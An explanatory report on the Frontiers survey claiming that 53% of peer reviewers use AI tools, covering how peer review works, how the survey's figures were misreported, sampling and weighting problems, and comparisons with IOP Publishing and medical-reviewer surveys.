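# The Frontiers survey of AI use among peer reviewers

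## How peer review works and where AI tools enter it

In peer review, other researchers in the field assess a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Reviewers have traditionally worked alone, relying on their own knowledge of the subject. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also had access to an AI system that can summarise a paper, explain its methods or write the review. In May and June 2025, the publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers about such tools. In December it announced, under the headline *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, that 53% of reviewers use them.

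The chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, listed four purposes of peer review when they explained their rules for 2027. Peer review helps a field find the results that deserve its attention, pushes authors to make their work sounder, shows outsiders which findings have some expert backing, and gives universities and funders a signal to use in hiring and grants. A reviewer therefore judges both whether the evidence supports the paper's main claims and whether the finding matters. The chairs describe the first judgment as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and the second as entirely subjective.

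### One manuscript's path through a journal

*Understanding the publication process*, from the non-profit scientific publisher PLOS, describes a typical route for a manuscript, though the details vary between journals. A technical editor first checks that the manuscript is complete, looking for problems like blurry figures or a missing ethics statement. An editor who knows the subject then decides whether the paper falls within the journal's scope and could meet its criteria. If not, the editor rejects it without sending it to outside reviewers, which researchers call a desk rejection.

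If the paper passes, the editor has to find reviewers, usually two or three people who work on the same topic and have no close tie to the authors. Finding them can take longer than the reviewing. Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot* reports that 55% of 139 surveyed editors of Australian journals rated finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge. Some described sending 30 or more invitations to get two reviewers.

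Reviewers who accept the invitation read the unpublished manuscript in confidence. At PLOS they typically have about two weeks. Each writes a report on what the paper claims, what is wrong or unclear, and often whether the journal should accept it. The editor reads the paper, weighs the reports, and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. A revised version goes back to the same editor, who checks whether the authors have dealt with the comments and may ask the original reviewers to look again. The journal formally accepts the paper after a final technical check.

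The editor sees the report but not how the reviewer produced it. Reviewers submit the same kind of document whether they spent two days on the paper or an hour, and whether or not they used a chatbot. To find out how common AI use is, researchers must therefore ask reviewers or look for traces of it in their reports.

### How conferences differ

In computer science, especially AI research, many of the most important papers appear at conferences. Unlike a journal, which takes manuscripts as they arrive, a conference receives them all by one deadline and must decide on them by another. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR set a paper deadline of 25 September 2026 and scheduled the release of reviews for 5 November. AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, gives its reviewers three weeks, from 15 October to 5 November 2026, according to its *Call for Papers*.

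At this scale, no editor can pick reviewers by hand. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how software assigned reviewers for AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The program scored each possible pairing of paper and reviewer by how closely the paper's text resembled the reviewer's earlier work, then adjusted the score for the reviewer's stated interest in the paper. It then searched for assignments with a high total score that kept each reviewer's load within limits. The search included some randomness and penalized patterns that might indicate collusion. In the first round, the program matched 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers in under half an hour.

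An area chair is a researcher who, much like a journal editor, oversees the reviewers of a set of papers and recommends decisions. Senior area chairs rank above them and, according to ICLR's guide for the role, help chase late reviewers, arrange emergency reviews and settle borderline cases. Some conferences also review in rounds. AAAI (2025) planned three reviewers for every paper in a first phase, rejected the weakest papers without hearing from their authors, and assigned more reviewers to the rest. Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, report that every paper received at least two human reviews, which suggests that some assigned reviewers never submitted their reviews.

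Conferences also require authors to review. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, anyone with three or more papers must review at least six, and the chairs may reject the papers of those who do not finish in time. Every submission must also have one author registered to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors has the publication record to qualify. A journal reviewer can decline an invitation without penalty, but a conference reviewer may have to read six papers by a fixed date, on topics an algorithm chose, and risk having their own papers rejected if they are late. This makes it more tempting to hand some of the work to AI. Unlike most journals, ICLR also publishes its anonymous reviews, including those of rejected papers, and its chairs encourage outsiders to analyse them.

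### What a language model can do for a reviewer

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, draft, edit and answer questions. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, across billions of documents, and is adjusted when it is wrong. As Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, developers then refine the model with human judgements. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, and the model learns to give similar answers. Current models can follow long technical arguments, and many can also search the web or run code. They still make mistakes, such as inventing references, and these are written as fluently as their correct answers.

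Reviewers can use AI tools at almost any point in a review, starting with understanding the paper. *AI in peer review* (2025), a Frontiers advice article for early-career researchers, suggests asking an LLM to summarise long sections, clarify jargon or explain an unfamiliar statistical approach, and then checking the answer against the original. Reviewers can also use an LLM to search for related work, asking whether anyone has already published a result or how similar studies handled the same problem, but they can't rely on a reference it supplies until they have found and read it.

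A more substantive use is checking the methods. The reviewer might ask the model whether a statistical test suits the data, whether the sample is large enough for the claim, or whether one step of a proof follows from the last. Checking correctness is the most laborious part of reviewing, and the model could save hours or catch an error that the reviewer would have missed. But it could also introduce a false objection into the report, which a reviewer who turned to the model for lack of expertise would struggle to notice.

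An LLM can also draft a report from a reviewer's notes, or from the manuscript alone, and it can polish a finished report by correcting the grammar and softening the tone. Polishing seems to be the most common use. In a 2025 survey of physical sciences researchers by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, reviewers who used AI did so most often to improve the flow and grammar of reviews they had written themselves, and next most often to summarise the article.

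To polish a review, an AI tool needs only the reviewer's own text, but to summarize a manuscript, it needs the manuscript itself. Hoch (2025) points out in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that many journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts.

Organisers sometimes also run AI systems themselves. AAAI-26 added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, and AISTATS will give authors an AI review along with the human ones for its 2027 meeting. Everyone knows that an AI wrote these reviews. The Frontiers figure concerns the AI tools that individual reviewers choose to use, which are less visible.

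Reviewers who use AI vary widely in how much of the review is their own work. Suppose a reviewer reads a trial of a new painkiller and notices that a quarter of the patients dropped out and the authors analysed only those who stayed. She writes down this and her other objections, then asks a chatbot to turn her notes into clear, courteous paragraphs. This is an AI-assisted review, in which a person makes the judgements and AI helps to read, check or edit. A second reviewer uploads the same manuscript to a chatbot, asks for strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation, changes a few words and submits the output. This is an AI-generated review, in which the text, and possibly the judgement, comes mainly from an AI system.

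Many cases fall in between. A reviewer may ask an AI tool for a list of possible weaknesses, check each against the paper and keep the four that hold up. The AI tool then raised the objections, but the reviewer vouched for them. Editors can't easily sort the reports they receive, either. IOP Publishing concluded that it is often difficult to tell a report written entirely by AI from one that a chatbot only reworded. A single percentage for reviewers who "use AI" counts both readers of the painkiller trial the same way.

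### Why reviewers turn to these tools

In AI research, the most obvious reason is the number of papers. AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track, and roughly 23,000 remained after compliance checks (AAAI, 2026), nearly twice the number reviewed the year before. To cope, the organisers enlarged the programme committee to over 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size.

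ICLR has grown faster still. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four reviews each. The 2027 conference drew about 60,000 submissions, more than all its earlier years combined, according to an October social media post by Hiemstra (2026). That number may include papers that the chairs have since removed, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. If all 60,000 were reviewed at the 2026 rate of about 3.9 reviews per submission, the previous year's reviewers would have had to write about 13 reviews each if the conference had not found more reviewers.

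The ICLR chairs observe that a fast-growing field has more newcomers than experts, so more authors do not necessarily mean more qualified reviewers. About 20% of the submissions to the 2026 conference had no author on the list of reviewers and chairs. The chairs also hold AI partly responsible for the load, because it lets people who cannot verify a paper's claims produce something that looks like a paper. Reviewers may therefore be using LLMs to handle a workload that LLMs helped to increase. But the chairs say that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to matter, so the tools cannot explain all of it.

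The evidence for journals is more mixed. The University of Washington describes a system with too many manuscripts and too few reviewers, and the Australian editors would agree. But Silverchair found that the pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025 in journals that use the ScholarOne submission system. If editors still struggle to find reviewers, the more likely causes are a faster rise in manuscripts and more refusals from the people they invite.

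Refusals are easy to understand, since journals rarely pay for reviews. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated from public data that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on reviews in 2020, and valued the time of US-based reviewers at more than $1.5 billion. They expected the true figures to be higher, because their data covered only some of the world's journals. According to Verma, graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, and their existing burdens make it tempting to automate. In *Motivations and barriers to engaging in peer review*, a 2026 interview study, one participant called reviewing "something I do late at night or during weekends". Others complained of deadlines too short for careful reading and little recognition from their institutions. A tool that saves an hour on each report is appealing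 in these conditions, regardless of its effect on the report's quality.

Some reviewers also have reason to use AI for help with English. International journals mostly publish in English, and a researcher who can spot a flawed experiment may still struggle to describe the flaw precisely and politely in that language. Early-career researchers quoted in *AI in peer review* valued AI for translation when reading and writing, and for the confidence it gave them with complex papers. For reviewers who struggle with English, an LLM may improve a report without changing its substance, and a ban on all AI use would disadvantage them more than native speakers.

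### Frontiers

Frontiers is a Swiss open-access publisher, which means that anyone can read its articles for free and that authors or their institutions generally pay a fee to publish. Its journals cover more than 1,700 academic fields by its own count, and like other publishers it relies on unpaid reviewers. It also builds AI tools for its own journals. Kamila Markram, its chief executive and co-founder, called it "an AI-native organisation" in Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning full publishing lifecycle*. Frontiers ran the 2025 survey itself and published the results in a whitepaper, a report issued without a journal's peer review. The policy recommendations in the whitepaper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential*, include mandatory transparency about AI use, more training and wider access to trustworthy tools. Because Frontiers develops AI tools and argues for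 their wider use, it has an interest in showing that most reviewers have already adopted them.

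## What the Frontiers survey asked and what it found

Frontiers published its whitepaper on 15 December 2025, about six months after it finished collecting answers. On the same day it posted a press release and the advice article for early-career researchers, and the two describe some results differently. *Nature* covered the survey that month and ran the story in print in January 2026. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites the story as December 2025 and *ARA* (2026) cites it as 2026, so a reader following the citations could think there were two surveys.

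The 1,645 respondents came from 111 countries, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which cites the *Nature* story. Frontiers describes them as active researchers. The survey asked about AI in writing papers, reviewing them and editing journals, and about trust, training and rules. The whitepaper presents the results up to about page 19, followed by recommendations to universities, funders, tool developers and publishers, and a framework for governing AI.

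A Chinese report-sharing site reposted the report's opening text a week after publication, under the title *科研与出版领域的负责任创新研究报告* (2025). The text includes a foreword by Kamila Markram, the chief executive of Frontiers, who argues that reviewers mostly use AI for "surface tasks" such as polishing language but could use it for deeper work on methods. Markram also describes AIRA, the AI assistant that Frontiers uses for quality checks in its review process.

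### The question behind the 53%

The 53% comes from the question "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" The question is about frequency, so the answers presumably formed a scale, and Frontiers had to decide which of them to count as use. The press release and the early-career article give only the total, without the answer options or the share of reviewers who chose each.

In the whitepaper, Frontiers follows the 53% with the remark that "regular use remains limited", and in *AI in peer review* it describes the same people as reviewers who "have tried" AI. The 53% is therefore probably everyone who gave an answer other than "never", from a reviewer who once asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test to one who uses a chatbot for every manuscript.

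News reports tended to overlook that some reviewers used AI only occasionally. Labmate Online's trade news story *Frontiers whitepaper finds that artificial intelligence has become embedded in peer review* (2025) described AI as part of "routine peer review". *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*, from the Asian American news site NextShark, said that half of reviewers "now rely on" it. Neither description fits well with Frontiers' own remark about regular use.

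The question also measures the share of reviewers who use AI, which can be very different from the share of reviews that involve it. Suppose 100 reviewers write ten reviews each and 53 of them use AI. AI has played some part in 53% of the reviews if those 53 use it every time, but in only about 11% if they each use it for two of their ten. The survey result is the same in both cases, so an editor can't conclude from it that half of the reports they receive involved AI.

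Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as an AI tool. A reviewer who runs a finished report through a grammar checker or a translation program might reasonably answer either way.

The 53% is a share of the respondents who review papers, but Frontiers does not give their number in the press release or the early-career article. If all 1,645 respondents review papers, the 53% is about 872 people. But the survey also covered authors and editors, and some of the authors may never have reviewed a paper. If a fifth of the respondents had not, for example, there would be about 697 AI users, or 42% of everyone surveyed.

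Several later accounts treat the result as a share of all researchers. *Nature*'s headline began "More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review". The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which develops standards for publishers and libraries, described the 53% as over half of all researchers globally in *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) likewise says that more than 50% of 1,600 academics surveyed had used AI while reviewing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* distinguishes researchers from reviewers, with more than 1,600 researchers surveyed and over 50% of reviewers using AI. The distinction matters most for researchers new to the profession, many of whom have not yet reviewed anything.

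### The 24% and the missing figure for 2024

Frontiers also reports that 24% of reviewers increased their use of AI over the past year, or since roughly mid-2024, as the survey ran in May and June 2025. This figure presumably includes both new users and existing users who now used AI more. One reviewer quoted in the whitepaper had first used AI for peer review about four months earlier and found that it "substantially cut down on time needed for each review".

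The 24% describes a change that respondents reported in 2025, in a study that Frontiers calls the first of its kind. NISO instead wrote that only 24% of researchers had used AI for peer review in 2024, and called the 53% a marked increase. Readers would conclude that use had more than doubled in about a year.

The survey's numbers also rule out a figure as low as 24% for the year before, as long as the 53% and the 24% refer to the same reviewers and both concern peer review. Everyone who increased their use must be using AI now, so the 24% who did are all part of the 53% who use it. The other 29% use AI now but did not increase their use, so they must have been using it a year earlier. At least 29% of reviewers were therefore already users, give or take a point for rounding.

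The true share of reviewers using AI a year earlier could be much higher. If everyone in the 24% already used AI and only began using it more often, at least 53% were users a year earlier and the share did not grow. If all of them were new users, the share grew by up to 24 percentage points. Anyone who gave up AI during the year would raise the earlier share further. The survey therefore shows that many reviewers were using AI more, but not how quickly the number of users was growing.

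### What reviewers use AI for

Writing reports was the most common use of AI, at 59%, according to NISO. It lists 29% for summarising a paper's findings and 28% for flagging misconduct. Frontiers adds in *AI in peer review* that around 19% use AI to examine methodology, statistics or the logic of an argument. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one task.

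NISO's three percentages most likely refer to the reviewers who use AI, although NISO describes this group only as researchers. They can't refer to all the reviewers in the survey, because if only 53% use AI at all, 59% can't be using it to write reports. If so, the shares of all reviewers are much smaller.

| Task | Reported share | Share of all reviewers, if the reported share covers AI users only |
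|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 59% | about 31% |
| Summarising findings | 29% | about 15% |
| Flagging misconduct | 28% | about 15% |
| Examining methods, statistics or logic | about 19% | about 10% |

The last row is the least certain, because Frontiers gives the 19% separately and introduces it only as "a small group". It is more likely a share of the reviewers who use AI, which would mean that only about one in ten of all reviewers has used it to examine a paper's methods or reasoning. If it is a share of all reviewers, more than a third of those who use AI have done so, which is harder to describe as surface use.

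Report writing is also a broad category. The early-career article lists drafting and polishing a report as a single item among common uses, so both reviewers of the painkiller trial would belong in the 59%. Frontiers treats drafting and polishing as surface-level work. That is fair for polishing, but a reviewer who has AI draft the report from the manuscript alone may be handing over the entire assessment.

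The 28% figure for flagging misconduct is harder to interpret because it could include checking for copied text, looking for manipulated images, or asking a chatbot whether anything in the data looks suspicious. Some of these checks are quick and mechanical, while others are close to the analytical work that Frontiers wants reviewers to do more of. Frontiers' early-career article doesn't list flagging misconduct among the common uses, although NISO's figures show it is almost as common as summarising.

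According to the press release, researchers in every region recognise lighter workloads and better communication as benefits of AI use. NextShark lists faster evaluations, clearer feedback and less repetitive work. Neither source gives a percentage for any of these benefits. All of them are self-reported, and a reviewer who finishes sooner is not in a good position to judge whether the review is better or worse as a result.

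### Differences by region and experience

The survey's largest differences were between regions. In China, 77% of respondents used AI for peer review, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, according to NISO. The figure for Africa is 65% in NISO's account and 66% in Frontiers' press release, probably because of rounding. NISO describes the respondents as researchers, while NextShark describes those in China as reviewers, which makes more sense for a question about reviewing. The published summaries don't give the number of respondents in each region. The survey had 1,645 respondents in 111 countries, an average of only about 15 per country.

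The need for help with English may explain part of the pattern, which would fit the gap between China and North America. It fits less well with Africa, where many researchers work in English and use was still far higher than in Europe. Differences in age could also contribute. If the Chinese respondents were newer to reviewing than the North Americans, experience would explain some of the regional gap, but the summaries don't break down the regional results by experience.

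Frontiers reports in *AI in peer review* that 61% of reviewers with five years of experience or less "use AI regularly", against 45% of those with more than 15 years. "Regularly" looks like a mistake. If it were accurate, about half the reviewers in these two groups would be regular users, as would nearly all of the 53% who use AI in peer review, yet Frontiers describes regular use as limited. More likely, the two figures are the 53% broken down by experience. 53% lies exactly halfway between them, and NISO presents them as rates of AI use in peer review, with no mention of regularity.

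The article doesn't specify whether experience means years of reviewing or years of research, and it gives no figure for people with a moderate amount of experience. Its explanations for the gap, such as confidence, time and help with English, are plausible, but Frontiers gives no percentages for them, so it is unclear how much they are based on the survey.

Almost half of the most experienced reviewers had used AI, compared with about six in ten of the newest. This 16-point gap is smaller than people often suggest when they talk about a generational divide. The gap between China and North America is nearly three times as large.

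### Where the 87% comes from

Many reports on the survey gave a much higher figure, 87%, for young researchers. This appears to be the share of early-career researchers who use AI for any part of their work, although the reports often presented it as a figure for peer review. Frontiers' own article for early-career researchers opens with AI as part of everyday work, "whether in drafting manuscripts, organizing ideas, or exploring literature", and then states that 87% of early-career researchers already use AI tools. It discusses peer review only after this, as an area where the rules are less clear.

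The 61% figure supports this reading. Early-career researchers and reviewers with up to five years' experience are not exactly the same group, and the article doesn't say how many years count as early-career. But the two groups must overlap heavily, so it would be strange if 87% of one used AI for reviewing and only 61% of the other did. A doctoral student who has never reviewed a paper but uses a chatbot to organise a thesis chapter would count towards the 87% but not the 61%, which covers only reviewers.

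The confusion seems to start with a sentence in the press release. Under a headline about peer reviewers, Frontiers wrote that researchers were keen to make better use of AI, and singled out early-career researchers ("87% adoption"), China (77%) and Africa (66%), without specifying what they used AI for. The regional figures seem to concern peer review. NISO reports them that way, and if they measured AI use in general, the rates for Europe (46%) and North America (31%) would be oddly lower than the survey's overall rate for reviewing alone. The sentence therefore probably combines two different measures, which a reporter working from the press release could not have known.

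The news sites then moved further from the original. Research Information repeated the phrase "87% adoption" under its own headline, *Most peer reviewers now use AI*. Labmate Online changed it to 87 per cent who reported use, in a story about AI in peer review. NextShark added a purpose that Frontiers had not claimed, writing that 87% of early-career researchers used AI "for manuscript evaluation". NISO, despite its trouble with the 24% figure, correctly gave 61% as the rate for peer review and left out the 87%.

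The gap between the 87% figure and the lower figure for reviewing suggests that a good number of young researchers use AI elsewhere in their work but keep it out of their reviews. If the two groups were identical, 26 in every 100 would be doing so. One early-career researcher quoted in the Frontiers article gives a possible reason: "I don't know what journals allow."

### Training and precautions

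Frontiers also asked how researchers learn to use AI and what they do to use it well. *AI in peer review* reports that 35% of all researchers are self-taught and that 18% do nothing to ensure best practice. The 35% seems to be a share of everyone surveyed, which would be about 576 people. The article doesn't specify which group the 18% is a share of.

That omission makes the 18% hard to assess. A researcher who never uses AI could truthfully answer that they do nothing. If the 18% includes such people, it may be very weak evidence of carelessness. If it covers only people who use AI, then nearly one user in five takes no precautions, which would be more serious, particularly for reviewers who handle other people's unpublished work.

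Being self-taught is less worrying in itself. Most people learned to use search engines without a course, and a researcher who has tested a chatbot on familiar papers may know its weaknesses better than one who attended an hour of training. But self-teaching is less likely to cover the rules, such as whether a reviewer may upload a confidential manuscript. Frontiers also writes that early-career researchers use AI the most but often get the least formal training, though it gives no percentage for this. Another researcher it quotes was "afraid of using it incorrectly".

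### The 75% who cannot tell whether journals use AI

NextShark reported that 75% of researchers cannot tell whether journals themselves use AI, and then described this as uncertainty about AI in editorial or production work. It attributes the figure to researchers in general and doesn't give the wording of the survey question. The figure does not appear in the press release or the early-career article.

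The meaning of the 75% figure could depend heavily on how Frontiers worded the question. It might have asked respondents whether the journals they publish in use AI, and found that 75% chose "don't know". Authors who had never thought about the matter would give that answer, and so would authors who had searched a journal's website and found nothing. Or Frontiers might have asked whether journals make their use of AI clear, in which case 75% of respondents would be complaining about disclosure. The tasks AI is used for also matter, since checking a manuscript for plagiarism is very different from helping an editor decide whether to reject it.

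NextShark's story also contains the most explicit misreading of the 87%, so its paraphrase of the 75% may also be inexact. Until the original question is known, the 75% supports only a loose claim that many researchers are unsure whether journals use AI.

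## How far the 53% can be generalised, and what other surveys found

The 53% describes the reviewers who answered Frontiers' questionnaire. It applies to reviewers in general only if those who answered resemble those who didn't, and if they understood the question and answered truthfully. Frontiers' press release, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, gives the number of respondents and the months of the survey, and describes the survey as global. Frontiers does not say there or in *AI in peer review* how the organisers found respondents, how many people they invited or whether anyone adjusted the results afterwards, and readers need these details to judge how far the figure can be generalised.

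### Where the respondents came from

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which its organisers choose whom to invite. A publisher can most easily build this list from its own contacts. For *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), IOP Publishing invited people who had reviewed for one of its journals, or co-authored a paper in one, in the previous six months.

If Frontiers did the same, its respondents already worked with the company, which would probably raise the figure. Kamila Markram writes in the whitepaper's foreword, included in *科研与出版领域的负责任创新研究报告*, that the company's policies encourage authors, editors and reviewers to use generative AI responsibly. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, a summary of the *Nature* story, adds that Frontiers has launched an AI platform for its reviewers. Reviewers under such policies have less reason to avoid AI than reviewers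 for a journal that forbids it.

Frontiers could also have shared an open link, for instance on social media. That would probably raise the figure too, since people who already care about AI are the most likely to click. A sample of authors from a large database would better represent researchers across publishers.

Other organisers of global surveys have published much more about their samples. cOAlition S, a group of research funders that promotes open access, surveyed researchers about its publishing proposals. For each region, the organisers listed how many researchers were in their database, how many answers they needed to represent the region, how many emails they sent and what response rate they required. They also described ways to adjust the results for differences between regions.

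### Who chose to answer

Frontiers does not give a response rate in the press release, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 1,645 respondents were most of the people invited or a tiny fraction. A smaller fraction leaves more room for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

This bias could run in either direction. Reviewers who enjoy using AI may be keen to answer a survey about it, but so may reviewers who are angry about AI. For *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers for medical journals in almost exactly the same weeks as Frontiers. They suspected that active users and people with strong concerns were both more likely to reply than people with little interest in the subject.

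A difference in response rates can have a large effect. Suppose 360 of 1,000 invited reviewers use AI. If 20% of the users reply but only 10% of the others do, the organisers receive 72 answers from users and 64 from non-users, and report that 53% of reviewers use AI when the true figure is 36%. If users are instead half as likely to reply as non-users, a true figure of 69% also comes out at about 53%. Sending more invitations wouldn't help, because the two groups would still reply at different rates.

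### The margin of error

The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n respondents is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Frontiers' result, p = 0.53 and n = 1,645, so the margin is about 2.4 percentage points and the range is roughly 51% to 55%.

The formula assumes a random sample and accounts only for chance differences in who is selected. If Frontiers' respondents came from its own contacts, or if AI users were more likely to reply, the true figure could lie far outside the range.

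The 2.4-point margin assumes a random sample in which all 1,645 respondents are reviewers, but some may not be. With 1,000 reviewers the margin would be 3.1 points, and with 500 it would be 4.4. The regional figures are even less precise. If 100 of the respondents worked in Africa, for example, the 65% for that region would have a margin of about nine points.

### Reweighting the regions

Survey organisers can correct some imbalances by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. If Chinese researchers made up 30% of a sample but only 15% of the world's reviewers, each of their answers would count for half as much. Frontiers doesn't mention weighting in its press release. The survey's regional rates differ widely, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many respondents came from each region.

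Take a population of reviewers that is 50% European, 30% North American, 15% Chinese and 5% African. At the regional rates that NISO lists, the overall rate would be

0.50 × 46 + 0.30 × 31 + 0.15 × 77 + 0.05 × 65 ≈ 47%.

With 35% from Europe, 15% from North America, 40% from China and 10% from Africa, it would be

0.35 × 46 + 0.15 × 31 + 0.40 × 77 + 0.10 × 65 ≈ 58%.

Both mixes are illustrative, not estimates of where the world's reviewers work, and they leave out India, Japan, Latin America and the Middle East, among others. But the same four rates give results 11 points apart, more than four times the margin of error, and Frontiers' headline that "most" reviewers use AI would be true only of the second mix. Moving ten percentage points of the mix from North America to China adds 4.6 points to the total.

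The right weights also depend on the question. Weighting each region by its number of reviewers suits an estimate of the share of reviewers who use AI, while weighting by the number of reviews each region produces suits an estimate of how many reviews might involve AI.

Weighting can correct for having too many respondents from China, but not for the possibility that the Chinese researchers who answered were keener on AI than those who ignored the invitation.

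### What respondents counted and what they admitted

Frontiers asked reviewers how often they use AI tools, and probably counted every answer except "never" as use. More people tend to report use when asked this way than when asked a plain yes-or-no question, because the wording implies that use is ordinary and there are several ways to admit to it. An occasional user might tick "rarely" on a scale but answer "no" when asked whether they use AI to review.

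The share of reviewers counted as AI users can depend heavily on how often they must use it to count. Ng and colleagues asked respondents how often they used chatbots for each of 12 steps of a review, from "always" to "never". For giving feedback to authors, 27% had used one at least rarely, but only 11% did so often or always. For summarising a manuscript's question and findings, the shares were 24% and 8%. If Frontiers' respondents divided in a similar way, roughly one in five would be a frequent user.

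The 53% is also self-reported, and some respondents had reasons to hide their AI use. Many journals restrict AI in reviewing, and a reviewer who has broken a journal's rules may not want to tell a publisher, even anonymously. Some colleagues also strongly disapprove. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering*, a survey of software engineering researchers by Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026), one participant wrote that reviewers caught using generative AI to write reviews "shouldn't be welcome in the community going forward". If one AI user in ten denied it to Frontiers, the true share among its respondents would be 59%.

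Some respondents may have over-reported their use because they interpreted "AI tools" very broadly, and a few because they wanted to seem up to date, but these errors were probably smaller than those from under-reporting. Dishonesty more likely lowered Frontiers' figure than raised it, whereas the choice of question and perhaps the sampling frame pushed it up. The published summaries don't give enough information to tell which effect was larger.

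### Frontiers' interest in the result

Frontiers builds AI tools and has also used the survey to argue about policy. Research Information reports that the company cited the whitepaper's finding when it issued new AI guidance, and argued that policies should reflect the current level of use rather than restrict it. Elena Vicario, its director of research integrity, said publishers should offer "roadmaps" for adopting AI instead of "roadblocks". This argument gets stronger as the percentage rises, because a ban on something most reviewers already do looks hard to enforce.

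An interest like this can shape a survey without anyone falsifying an answer, because the organiser decides whom to invite, how to word the questions, which answers count as use and which figure goes in the headline. Frontiers chose the total for any use, which is higher than the figure for regular users.

None of this makes the 53% wrong. Frontiers also published results that do little for its case, and Ng and colleagues cite two: only 21% of respondents agreed that AI use increases their trust in publishers, and 45% were concerned about misuse. Other publishers have interests too. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025), by IOP Publishing's reviewer engagement manager, explains that IOP does not let reviewers use generative AI to write any part of a report, so a high rate of use would be awkward for IOP. A reader who distrusts Frontiers' figure because of who paid for it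 would have to distrust IOP's lower figure for the same reason. Comparing the methods and results of several surveys is more useful than judging each by who paid for it.

### IOP Publishing's survey of physical scientists

IOP Publishing ran its survey in August 2025, about two months after Frontiers finished. It invited 30,570 researchers, gave them two weeks to reply and sent two reminders. It received 348 responses, a response rate of 1.1%. The most respondents came from India (62), followed by China (51) and the United States (24).

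The company asked whether they had ever used any AI tools to support them with peer review. IOP Publishing reports that 113 of the 348, or 32%, said yes. Those 113 then chose from a list of uses, and about half picked more than one:

- 73 had put a finished review into an AI tool to improve its flow and grammar.
- 46 had used AI to digest or summarise the article.
- 30 had translated a review into English.
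- 15 had turned a short review or a bulleted list into a longer one.
- 6 had uploaded part of an article, such as the abstract, and asked for a review.
- 6 had uploaded the full article and asked for a review.

Another 24 described other uses, such as clarifying an unfamiliar topic or checking the references.

These options are more specific than Frontiers' single category for writing reports, which accounted for 59%. In IOP's survey, 65% of users had polished a finished review, 13% had expanded a shorter one, and at most 11% had uploaded all or part of an article and asked for a review of it. If Frontiers' respondents behaved similarly, most of its 59% were editing their own words. However, people may be more willing to admit to polishing than to having a chatbot do the review, particularly to a publisher that forbids it.

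Of 343 respondents, 41% expected generative AI to have a positive effect on peer review, 37% a negative effect, and 22% a neutral effect or none. Among junior researchers, 48% expected a positive effect, compared with 34% of senior researchers. In IOP's 2024 survey, 29% expected a positive effect and 36% were neutral, but IOP Publishing warns against direct comparison because the 2024 sample was much larger and came from a different population.

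Respondents were less keen on AI when they imagined being the author. If a reviewer used AI to write the report on a paper they had co-authored, 57% would be unhappy, and 42% would be unhappy even if the reviewer only used it to augment the report. Feetham-Walker calls this a contradiction, since a third of the same researchers use AI in their own reviews. The totals don't show that, because the 32% who had used AI and the 57% who would be unhappy add up to 89%, so in principle the two groups might not overlap at all. Someone in both groups could also be consistent, if they used a chatbot to fix their grammar but objected to one writing the whole report. To show a double standard, IOP would have to publish how the AI users answered the question about their own papers.

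A survey with a response rate as low as IOP's can settle little by itself. IOP received 348 answers and doesn't know whether the other 30,222 people it invited use AI. If none of them did, the rate among everyone invited would be 0.4%, and if all of them did, it would be 99%. Neither figure is believable, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

Milder assumptions still change the result a great deal. If 1.9% of AI users and slightly under 1% of non-users replied, the true rate of AI use among those invited would be about 19%. If non-users were instead twice as likely to reply as users, it would be about 49%. In both cases the response rates differ by less than one percentage point, which no one at IOP could have noticed. The standard margin of error for IOP's result, just under five points, gives a much narrower range of 28% to 37%.

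IOP may also have lowered its figure by inviting co-authors as well as reviewers to take the survey and putting the question to everyone. A doctoral student who had co-authored one paper and never reviewed any would have answered "no" and been counted as a reviewer who doesn't use AI.

### Medicine and software engineering

Ng and colleagues avoided that problem by excluding anyone who had not reviewed for a medical journal in the previous two years. They collected the addresses of corresponding authors from articles added to the biomedical database MEDLINE over six weeks in autumn 2024. They sent 72,851 invitations, of which about 6,200 bounced and nearly 33,000 went unopened. They received 1,260 replies, or 1.9% of the invitations delivered and 3.7% of those opened.

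The survey ran from 28 April to 16 June 2025. Of the 1,058 people who answered the question about reviewing, 70.3% had never used an AI chatbot for it, so about 30% had. By comparison, 88% of respondents had used ChatGPT for some purpose. Use in reviewing was higher among men (37%) than women (24%), and higher among early-career (37%) and mid-career researchers (39%) than senior ones (25%). The team counted researchers as early-career if they had finished their formal education less than five years earlier.

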